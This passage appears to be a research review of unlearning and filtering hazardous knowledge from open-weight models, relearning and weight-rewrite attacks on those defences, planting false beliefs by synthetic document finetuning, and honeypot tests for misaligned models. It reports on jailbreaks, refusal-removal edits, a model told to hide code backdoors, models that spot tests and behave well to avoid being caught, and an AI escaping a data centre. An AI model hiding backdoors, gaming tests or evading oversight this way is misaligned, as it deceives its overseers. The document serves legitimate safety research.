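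They repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%. The table compares RMU with their best combination of methods. A model that guessed would score about 25% on the hazardous-knowledge questions.

| Facts | Original accuracy | RMU, before and after retraining | Best combination, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
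| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The combination also left general knowledge almost intact, with MMLU accuracy of 64–65% compared with 65% for the original. But most of the improvement came from Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method in the combination that removes dominant directions from each training update. Adding the new method to RMU alone barely helped on biology, where retraining still raised accuracy to 48.7%.

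A score near guessing is what removal should produce, but slow recovery can produce it too. Xiao and colleagues' own theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k as roughly

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t),

where σₖ² is how much the activity varies along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose that c · σₖ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction and 0.0005 for a minor one. After 100 steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction but only 5% along the minor one. After 10,000 steps, it has reversed 99% of both. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining can't reliably rebuild the minor directions even in the long run, because the updates from different examples tend to cancel out. Their results fit either view, so the method may have removed the facts or only made them slow to extract.

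### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach is to train a new model from random weights by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that matching outputs isn't enough to remove the knowledge from an existing model. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

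*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly reports that, across several unlearning methods, models that seemed to have forgotten information still differed in their internal activity from models retrained without it. These differences made the information faster to recover.

A developer who wants to remove Korean from a bilingual model doesn't usually have an English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned Korean from the bilingual model and trained a fresh student model to imitate the result. The student learned to behave like the unlearned model but didn't acquire most of the knowledge still hidden in that model's weights. These students relearned the removed knowledge far more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked on arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication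 and division but keep addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to throw away. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing.

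The results were weaker on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google had already trained. Relearning became slower, but general knowledge fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for the repair. It was 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments. A large developer could use more text, but this explanation still needs testing at that scale.

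### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If a model never sees a hazardous fact, and can't infer it from what it does see, no one can extract that fact from it. *Deep Ignorance*, the largest of these tests of filtering, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

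The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Adding false documents about biology brought no clear further benefit.

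Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the hazardous-biology benchmark, so its scores don't measure only hazardous knowledge. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing the options together.

Filtering may be harder for larger models. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether models that learn more from each document need much more extensive filtering. They also report that a filter used for gpt-oss was ineffective. Existing work suggests that filtering out a whole scientific field is more durable than filtering out a niche topic. Knowledge of cyberattacks would also be hard to filter out without losing knowledge that defenders need.

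Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a model could start even further from the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of these after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps. For each model, they measured how much medical text an attacker had to train it on before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

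At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million with suppression during pretraining. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at about 1 billion. General performance changed little, though biology knowledge declined somewhat.

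But every model caught up within the attack budget, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, before it has learned many of the facts that a question would test. The result supports adding suppression to filtering, but the 20-fold gain may not carry over to larger models or hazardous subjects.

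### Why removal doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no trace of a subject may not need long to learn it. Mutual information describes what the model reveals now, but the speed of relearning also depends on how its outputs respond when training changes the weights.

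One of their examples is a model with two weights, a and b. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is a · b · x. A model with a = 0 and b = 1 and a model with both weights at 0 each output 0 whatever the input, so neither output holds any information about the answer. With a step size of 1, one step of ordinary training adds (1 − ab) · b to a, and (1 − ab) · a to b. The model that starts with b = 1 reaches a = 1 after one step and always answers correctly from then on. This training doesn't change the model with both weights at 0, so it never learns.

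In a real model, the remaining harmless material can serve the same role as b = 1. A model trained on thousands of ordinary biology papers has already learned useful concepts, even if none of those papers was hazardous. Filtering makes the weights independent of the missing documents, but it doesn't stop the model from learning quickly from them if somebody supplies them.

Rosati and colleagues also point out that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs, so an attacker can rewrite a model into an equivalent one that holds the same information but learns faster. A guarantee based only on information must apply equally to both versions, so it can't guarantee more resistance than the version that learns fastest has. In one run with a small language model they had put through unlearning, such a rewrite cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

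Rosati and colleagues then applied this idea to the published *Deep Ignorance* models, using a short attack of a few hundred training steps. Without a rewrite of the weights, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. After the rewrite, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The opposite rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from it. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once the attacker can choose the form of the weights.

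This goes somewhat further than their results. On questions that weren't part of the training, the filtered model scored 45.3% without the rewrite and 54.0% with it, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model, so the rewrite closed more than half of the gap. The scores are averages over three runs that varied a good deal, so the remaining difference is uncertain. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, which predates the challenge and doesn't test such rewrites. The measured advantage of filtering is therefore less secure than it seemed, but it hasn't disappeared. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, and that only a guarantee based on information alone is impossible.

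None of this weakens the case for removing knowledge to guard against extraction. In the two-weight example, the model learned the answer because the training examples contained it. An attacker without those examples would not have got the answer from either model.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker who has the right text may not need to train the model. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well, because the filtered models could still use facts they lacked when the prompt supplied them.

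Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no defence in the study withstood further training combined with putting the text in the prompt. Casper and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem for released weights.

How much this helps an attacker is uncertain. Somebody who can find the right paper can read it without the model, so a model that only repeats the paper adds little. A model that explains the paper, combines it with others and finds mistakes in a plan could add much more. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their field. Casper and colleagues expect that the same may hold for models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If it does hold, a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge would still be at a disadvantage when searching for it.

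A closed model's ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage. The developer could train the model without the hazardous knowledge and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database that contains it. Those users would get the help they need, and anyone who stole the weights would learn much less from them.

### What to require before releasing weights

Developers who want to prevent extraction need to remove the knowledge or keep the model from learning it. To show that the knowledge is gone, they should test the model on hazardous facts it could have learned in pretraining, and try to recover some of those facts by retraining it on others. It isn't enough for the model to refuse or do badly on direct questions. The combined method of Xiao and colleagues comes close to meeting this standard on models with about 8 billion parameters, but outside attackers still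 need to test it.

Independent testing matters because defences usually look better in the papers that introduce them. According to Casper and colleagues, such papers often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked defences added after pretraining, the most resistant one withstood only several hundred steps of training. Among leading open-weight models, Casper and colleagues knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

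A developer can judge a defence against relearning by how much time, money and effort it adds to an attack. So far, defences have added little. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text could be a bigger obstacle, though they say it is unclear how much of one. Removal therefore protects most when the hazardous details are hard to find. If they are in papers that anyone can download, removal only adds the work of finding those papers and training the model on them or putting them in the prompt. If that work wouldn't deter the attackers a developer is worried about, it is safer not to release the weights.

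## Whether false facts protect released weights better than missing ones

An attacker can often tell when a model lacks a fact, because it outputs "I don't know" or a different answer each time. The attacker can then look elsewhere. A convincing false answer doesn't have these signs, so some researchers have proposed teaching models falsehoods about hazardous subjects.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that a model that can't tell its real facts on a subject from its fake ones is almost as badly off as one that knows nothing about it. The same goes for an attacker who relies on the model. If a fifth of its facts are false and a project depends on ten of them, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The attacker doesn't know which facts are false, and each failed attempt uses up time, money and materials. Failure can also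 attract attention. Roger's example is an AI that tries to hack its way out of a data centre when 90% of the software flaws it knows about are fake. Trying a fake flaw would probably get the AI caught.

This argument works only if the attacker can't recover the true answers from the weights and can't check the false ones against another source.

### False answers after a jailbreak

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tried the idea on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used SDF to teach it false information about four dangerous topics, usually with about 40,000 documents. The retrained model still refused direct requests about these topics, so they jailbroke both it and the original with a prompt containing 400 examples. The retrained model then almost always gave the false information.

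They also tried an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. After 250 search steps, the retrained model gave the false information every time. The same attack failed on the original model, so they had no true answer to compare with. The difference also suggests that the training made the model somewhat easier to jailbreak. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the model's safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.9. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

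These tests show which answer the model gives when it complies, but not whether the true answer is gone. Retraining can bring it back, as it did after Deeb and Roger trained models on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that further training on unrelated maths problems didn't weaken planted beliefs, but they didn't test training aimed at recovering the true answers. They suggest a stricter test, which a model passes if it still can't tell the planted facts from the true ones after being trained to do so. Following Deeb and Roger's approach, a developer could plant a hundred false facts, train the model to recognise fifty of them as false and test it on the other fifty.

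Wang and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could cross-check the model's answers, or whether a model with search tools would find the truth and help the attacker anyway. The false answers have to be believable. One of their published examples calls for harmless kitchen ingredients, which would stop a careless attacker from doing damage, but anyone who knows a little chemistry would see that it was wrong and keep looking.

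### Corrupted documents at a larger scale

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expected false facts to make their filtered models even more resistant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 biology documents in two ways. The weakly corrupted version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert, so it kept school-level biology but replaced more advanced details, such as numbers, technical terms and the names of genes and organisms, with wrong ones. The strongly corrupted version changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining.

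Filtering had already removed much of the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. On the harder-to-guess questions, the milder filter reduced accuracy from about 44% to 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Adding corrupted documents made the filtered models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but only on multiple-choice questions. It didn't help against the other attacks and sometimes made the models less resistant. The false documents also often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* found no compelling evidence of a benefit over filtering alone.

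The researchers suspect that so much biology-flavoured text helped the models spot likely answers without knowing the facts. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to create a coherent false belief. If one corrupted recipe gives the baking temperature for a cake as 450°F, another as 275°F and a third as 600°F, the model has no single false temperature to learn. Wang and colleagues' results support this second explanation. All their documents on a topic described the same false world, and they found this consistency crucial. On their strictest measure of belief, rephrasing the description of that world many times worked about as well as writing varied documents.

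False facts are much easier to keep consistent for four procedures than for a whole scientific field, where thousands of them have to fit with each other and with the true science the model keeps. Casper and colleagues see false beliefs as a possible complement to refusals and unlearning, but list scale among the unsolved problems.

A smaller experiment in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar result. The researchers trained chat models with 1.7 billion parameters to answer harmful requests incompetently. This training was largely ineffective against attacks, while circuit breaking worked. However, the main experiment measured how often the models answered correctly, not whether a wrong answer would fool an attacker, which is supposed to be the main advantage of false facts.

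### How a false answer can reveal the true one

A planted falsehood can carry information about the truth, because the developer has to make sure that the two differ. Filtering out a document avoids this problem, since nothing replaces the document. A falsehood can be informative even if the original fact is otherwise gone from the weights, as the following examples assume.

An attacker who considers both answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely lacks 1 bit of information. If the developer always plants the opposite of the true answer, an attacker who knows this and gets "no" from the model can conclude that the answer is "yes". The planted answer is therefore a simple encoding of the true one and gives the attacker the same full bit.

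Now take a fact with four equally likely options. The attacker lacks log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The developer picks one of the three wrong options at random and trains the model to give it. An attacker who knows this can rule that option out, but the other three remain equally likely. The attacker still lacks log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the planted answer has revealed

2 − 1.585 = 0.415 bits.

The chance of guessing correctly rises only from 1/4 to 1/3. With n options, the leak is log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

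| Number of options | Chance of a correct guess with the fact missing | Chance when the attacker knows that a random wrong answer replaced it | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 0.415 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 0.152 bits |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.014 bits |

Small leaks compound when a project needs several facts. For ten independent facts with four options each, the chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 1,050,000 if the facts are missing, and rises to about 1 in 59,000 with small leaks. That is still very low, but it is almost 18 times higher.

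A planted answer leaks nothing only if the developer chooses it without regard to the truth. A quarter of the planted answers would then be correct by chance if each question had four options, or half for yes-or-no facts. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) describes a method that instead trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Models trained this way refused over 90% of open-ended questions about particular people. Equal probabilities don't identify the true answer or rule out a false one, but they also don't prove that the weights have lost the fact.

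The leak can be much larger than 0.415 bits if the wrong answers aren't random. If whoever writes the falsehoods always moves to the next option on the list, or always doubles a quantity, an attacker who works out the pattern can reverse it and recover all the correct answers. A language model that writes thousands of false documents could easily follow such patterns.

False documents can also teach true facts. If a rewritten paper changes one important detail and keeps nine others, a model that learns from it picks up nine correct details it wouldn't have if it had never seen the paper. *Deep Ignorance* points out that properly written false text can't teach correct facts, but this is hard to guarantee when rewriting a real paper, because the rewriter may miss something.

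### False answers that appear only after an attack

The strongest evidence for using false answers to protect released weights comes from *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), whose method doesn't try to change what the model believes. It trains open-weight models to behave normally until someone removes their refusals, and then to answer hazardous requests fluently but with mistakes in critical places. Public tools can remove refusals by editing the weights, often within minutes. The training simulates such an edit and rewards the edited model for wrong answers to hazardous requests, while keeping the unedited model refusing those requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

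A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn this kind of switch. Russinovich taught a model to produce a marker phrase only when the simulated edit was active. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real edit and in 99.98% afterwards.

The main test covered eight models from five families, and seven met the criteria set in advance. After an attack, 51–90% of their answers to new hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. This was 27–84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. A language model judged the answers. A human expert who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the model's fatal verdicts, but also found fatal flaws in many answers it had passed. Correcting for the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defence.

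A single wrong answer doesn't stop an attacker who can ask again. Russinovich generated 64 answers to each of 24 requests and combined the most common value for each critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, both of which had met the criteria. An attacker who could check every proposed detail, but not supply missing ones, could get a complete procedure for 41.7% of requests on Qwen3-14B.

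Outside information weakened the defence further. When Russinovich trained the attacked Qwen3-14B on unchecked hazardous answers from another source, the share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. The share of critical details it got right rose from 16% to 38%, still below the 53% for an attacked model without the defence. The result depended heavily on the new data. The same training with deliberately false answers did not repair the defended model, and it reduced the undefended model's share of correct details from 53% to 16%.

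The method is a form of suppression, since the models' scores on hazardous-knowledge questions didn't fall. It gives no protection against a jailbreak that uses only prompts, since the false answers depend on the edit. It also works only for a model's first release, because attackers can use a clean copy of the same model if one is already public.

### Who else gets the false answers

Many people who ask about a dangerous subject have good reasons, such as preventing an accident or treating someone who has been exposed. A developer who makes a planted falsehood hard for attackers to detect also makes it hard for these people to detect. A model that lacks a fact can mislead them too, because models sometimes make up answers, but a planted falsehood is designed to be convincing.

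*Fool's Gold* is most likely to mislead people who download a modified copy without knowing about the defence. Some false procedures may also be more dangerous than the true ones. In a sample of answers from defended models, 6.9% could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. A developer would have to check that every planted mistake makes a procedure fail safely, and Russinovich says the study doesn't establish how to do this.

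A defence can also damage knowledge of related topics. Wang and colleagues found no drop on a college chemistry test after planting falsehoods on related topics, though they call this evidence preliminary. Russinovich asked seven defended models about ordinary laboratory protocols. On average, the share of correct answers fell by about one percentage point before an attack and three points afterwards. On gpt-oss-20b, it fell by almost ten points after an attack. Even before an attack, that model gave specific wrong answers about five percentage points more often, so the defence could mislead people who had never tampered with the model.

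Planted falsehoods may also become less useful over time while remaining harmful. Roger warns that people could catalogue them, or generate many answers and filter them using an outside source. Once a catalogue is public, attackers know what to ignore. The developer can't replace the falsehoods in copies already downloaded, and honest users who haven't seen the catalogue will still believe them.

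Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who use SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model they have done so, even if they don't reveal which facts are false, and announce it publicly. One reason is that current models often express discomfort at being taught falsehoods, and nobody has settled whether such preferences matter morally. They also worry about whether models will trust what developers tell them. A public announcement would also warn honest users to check what they read.

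Telling a model that it was trained on false facts need not undo the training. When Wang and colleagues told models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, the models' belief in the planted facts fell only slightly. But a public announcement also warns attackers. If the developer flipped yes-or-no facts, attackers can recover the truth by reversing the model's answers. They will also be harder to fool if the developer picked random wrong answers from a hundred options, but they will learn almost nothing about the right one. A developer who plans to disclose the technique should therefore choose falsehoods that don't reveal the truth to attackers who know how they were chosen.

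### Why removal comes first

Developers need to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights they release, but they don't need to replace it. They want to keep attackers from getting the right answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model has another answer in its place. Replacement alone also isn't enough, because the true answer can remain in the model alongside a false one, and further training can extract it. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF often, but not always, implants a genuine belief, and this risk remains even when the false belief is deeply held.

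After the real knowledge is removed, false facts can still waste an attacker's time, but so far there is little evidence that they make relearning harder. Suppression during pretraining, which Glarou and Jaggi tested, has better support as an addition to filtering and doesn't mislead anyone. Any claim that false facts add further resistance would also have to hold up when attackers rewrite the weights into an equivalent form, which Rosati and colleagues showed can greatly reduce the measured advantage of filtering.

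False facts are most useful when a developer has trained a model on hazardous text and can't afford to start again, attackers have no other good source of the correct information, and a failed attempt would be a serious setback for them. Even then, the developer should assume that attackers already have a list of the falsehoods when deciding whether the weights are safe to release.

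## Implanting false beliefs for honeypot tests

A honeypot is a test scenario designed so that a misaligned model will reveal itself through an observable action. A developer might lead a model to believe that nobody reviews a certain kind of code, then watch whether it hides anything there. For released weights, implanting false facts is at most an addition to removing knowledge, but this kind of honeypot doesn't work unless the model believes a false fact.

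During a honeypot test, the model only has to act as it would if the implanted claim were true. Its original knowledge can remain in the weights as long as it doesn't change what the model does in the scenario. It doesn't matter if retraining could recover that knowledge, or if the model would work out the truth after a month of use.

### Why repeating the claim isn't enough

A model can learn to say that reviewers skip certain code and still write every program as if reviewers read each line. Some models do the opposite and act on a claim that they reject when asked to think about it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that a tester could look up. The tester therefore has to measure the tendency that the test depends on, which in a honeypot is the tendency to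 act on the claim.

If the model privately disbelieves the claim, good behaviour tells the tester almost nothing. An aligned model behaves well because it has no wish to do otherwise, and a misaligned model that suspects a trap behaves well to avoid getting caught. Suppose that a misaligned model takes the bait with probability b if it believes the claim, and never if it doesn't. If q is the chance that it believes the claim, it passes the test with probability

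1 − b · q.

If b = 0.9 and a misaligned model always believes the claim, it passes only 10% of the time. If it has a 20% chance of believing the claim, it passes 82% of the time. Suppose the tester starts with a 10% suspicion that the model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. A pass should lower that suspicion to about 1% in the first case, but only to about 8% in the second. If the model never believes the claim, the suspicion should stay at 10%.

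Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. According to a passage from the system card that Willison reproduced, the model often said in all three that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that it also recognised the test when it didn't say so, and didn't trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real situation.

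When a model doesn't believe the scenario, its bad behaviour can be hard to interpret too. A model that thinks the scenario is fiction may blackmail a character because blackmail seems to fit the story.

### A honeypot for hidden backdoors

Besides planting falsehoods about dangerous topics, Wang and colleagues used SDF to build a small honeypot. They wrote two system prompts for a coding assistant. In one, they asked it to be helpful, and in the other, they told it to meet each request but also hide a backdoor (a secret way into the program) that the user wouldn't easily notice. They then trained the model on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "# ignore the below code".

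A model trying to hide a backdoor now has a reason to write that comment. The developer can find the comment with a text search, which is much easier than finding a subtle backdoor by reading the code.

Under the malicious prompt, the model tried to insert a backdoor almost every time. After SDF it sometimes added an "ignore" comment as well, so the honeypot caught some of its attempts. Yet the model hardly believed that reviewers skip code marked this way. Wang and colleagues gave it descriptions of a world where they do and of the real world, and asked it to reason about which was more likely. It almost never chose the false one. It still sometimes used the claim when it had a backdoor to hide, so the honeypot could work even though the model knew the truth.

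The usefulness of such a trap depends on how often it catches a misaligned model and how often it flags a harmless one. If a misaligned model took the bait in 30% of independent runs, it would go undetected through ten runs only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). A low detection rate is therefore good enough if the misses are random. But if the model avoids the bait because it recognizes that the claim is false, it will do so in every run, and repeating the test won't help. The tester also needs to know how often a harmless model writes the same comment, for instance to mark messy code for later cleanup.

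This was an easy case for a honeypot. The prompt instructed the model to misbehave, so it didn't have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. A model with secret aims would have more reason to check whether the claim was true, because relying on a false one would expose it. Wang and colleagues call their set-up a toy and suggest repeating the test on models trained to conceal their misalignment.

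They also found that SDF wasn't necessary, since the honeypot also worked when they put the claim about reviewers in the system prompt. They expect SDF to be more useful when a model would ignore a prompt that it disbelieves.

### How deep planted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues studied when planted claims hold up under closer examination. They implanted 24 false facts from four plausibility classes, usually one at a time, in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

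| Class | Example of an implanted falsehood | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event, but no basic knowledge |
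| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, if the model looks closely |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, a recent method, to them. For SDF, they used their standard mix of synthetic documents and ordinary web pages.

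The smart-oven code and the bakery's maintenance budget are tests of indirect reasoning. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one. Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the planted facts in such tasks, though they used the egregious ones less. A model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

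Edited models did badly. Editing suits short associations, such as giving France a different capital, but a detailed story needs many linked claims. When Slocum and colleagues kept each claim short, the model couldn't connect it to the others, but adding context made the edits less precise. Making many more edits per claim didn't help.

These results exclude the judge's ambiguous verdicts. That is reasonable for comparing two beliefs, but a honeypot tester has to count them, because a model that doesn't act clearly either way hasn't taken the bait.

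Slocum and colleagues challenged the planted beliefs in three ways. They told the models that their training had included a falsehood, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly kept it, except for some of the egregiously false facts, and often tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the planted story.

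Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that the false fact was true. It answered direct questions much as an SDF model would, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The SDF models' scores fell only slightly under the same instruction, so they were probably doing more than pretending.

A model that reasons before it acts might reject an implanted false belief. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason step by step. They had it think in up to 30 steps, imagine working on the question for between five seconds and a day, or write an exact amount of text. They also told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. More thinking made almost no difference. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on the more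 plausible facts it usually switched from the true version to the false one.

Slocum and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at 1,200 tokens, roughly 900 words, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. An agent working on a long task may reason for much longer. They also point out that nobody has trained current models to question their own factual beliefs, and that later models may be better at it.

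Across three families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the planted facts as strongly as the smaller ones, or more so. The GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models tested, showed especially strong belief. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for models that know more about how developers test them.

### Choosing a claim the model can believe

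Plausibility made the biggest difference throughout these tests, and a developer can estimate it before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false answers. For most of their measures, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF later worked. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted SDF's success much less well.

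The claim in Wang and colleagues' honeypot is difficult by this standard, and Slocum and colleagues, who reused it, classed it as egregious. When they trained the model on 40,000 different documents, 80% of its answers to open questions agreed with the claim. Agreement fell to 50% when they trained for just as long on 2,000 repeated documents. Such repetition did not lower agreement much for more plausible facts.

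A tester can often avoid the difficulty by making a narrower claim. The claim that reviewers everywhere skip certain comments conflicts with much of a model's knowledge of programming. The tester could instead claim that one company's new review tool hides the code below those comments. This conflicts with very little of the model's knowledge, since the tool isn't in its training data. Nobody has compared the two claims, but the results for recent events suggest that the second would be much easier to implant.

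The variety of the documents matters too. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the implanted fact in indirect tasks. A tester who asked only direct questions would therefore not notice that paraphrases of one description had worked less well than a varied collection until the honeypot failed.

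It made no clear difference whether the documents credited the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. The documents did have to be consistent and state the claim plainly. They are cheap to produce, at about $80 per fact for a full set with the small model that Slocum and colleagues mostly used, and $16 with a cheaper one.

### What probes can and can't detect

A model that only acts as if a claim were true might still represent it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. While the model reads a statement, its activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

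score = w · h + c.

It labels the statement true if the score is above zero and false otherwise. Training finds the w and c that best separate statements known to be true from those known to be false.

Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements unrelated to the planted facts. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the planted fact and one matching the truth. For both prompted and SDF models, the probe usually labelled the falsehood true and the truth false. The main exceptions were the egregious facts.

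This result is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. Prompted models also passed, although they often dropped the claim under pressure. The standard probe also detects only what separates true from false in ordinary statements, so it can miss a difference specific to planted facts.

The adversarial probe tests for that difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to tell true statements from false ones, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. They included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

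These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. Among the SDF facts, they missed only the most plausible: all the events after the end of the training data, and three of the five before it. This is probably because the model knows little that contradicts these facts. A model that has read nothing about an event can store a false account of it just as it would store a true one. A false law of gravity conflicts with what the model knows about orbits and tides, and that conflict may leave a pattern that the probe can learn.

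But a probe can pick out a planted fact even when the model doesn't disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents used words related to surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected this difference in style rather than any doubt in the model about what it had read.

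The researchers also gave the probe labels showing which of the other facts were false. A model under test wouldn't have these labels, so it would have to notice the pattern by itself and understand what it meant. Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could do this. If an adversarial probe detects a belief implanted for a short honeypot on today's models, that is a reason to examine the model's behaviour more closely, but it isn't enough to reject the belief.

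### When the model knows the fact but doesn't use it

Even a sincere belief is useless in a honeypot test if the model doesn't recall it. A fact's salience is how readily the model brings it up, and either too much or too little causes problems.

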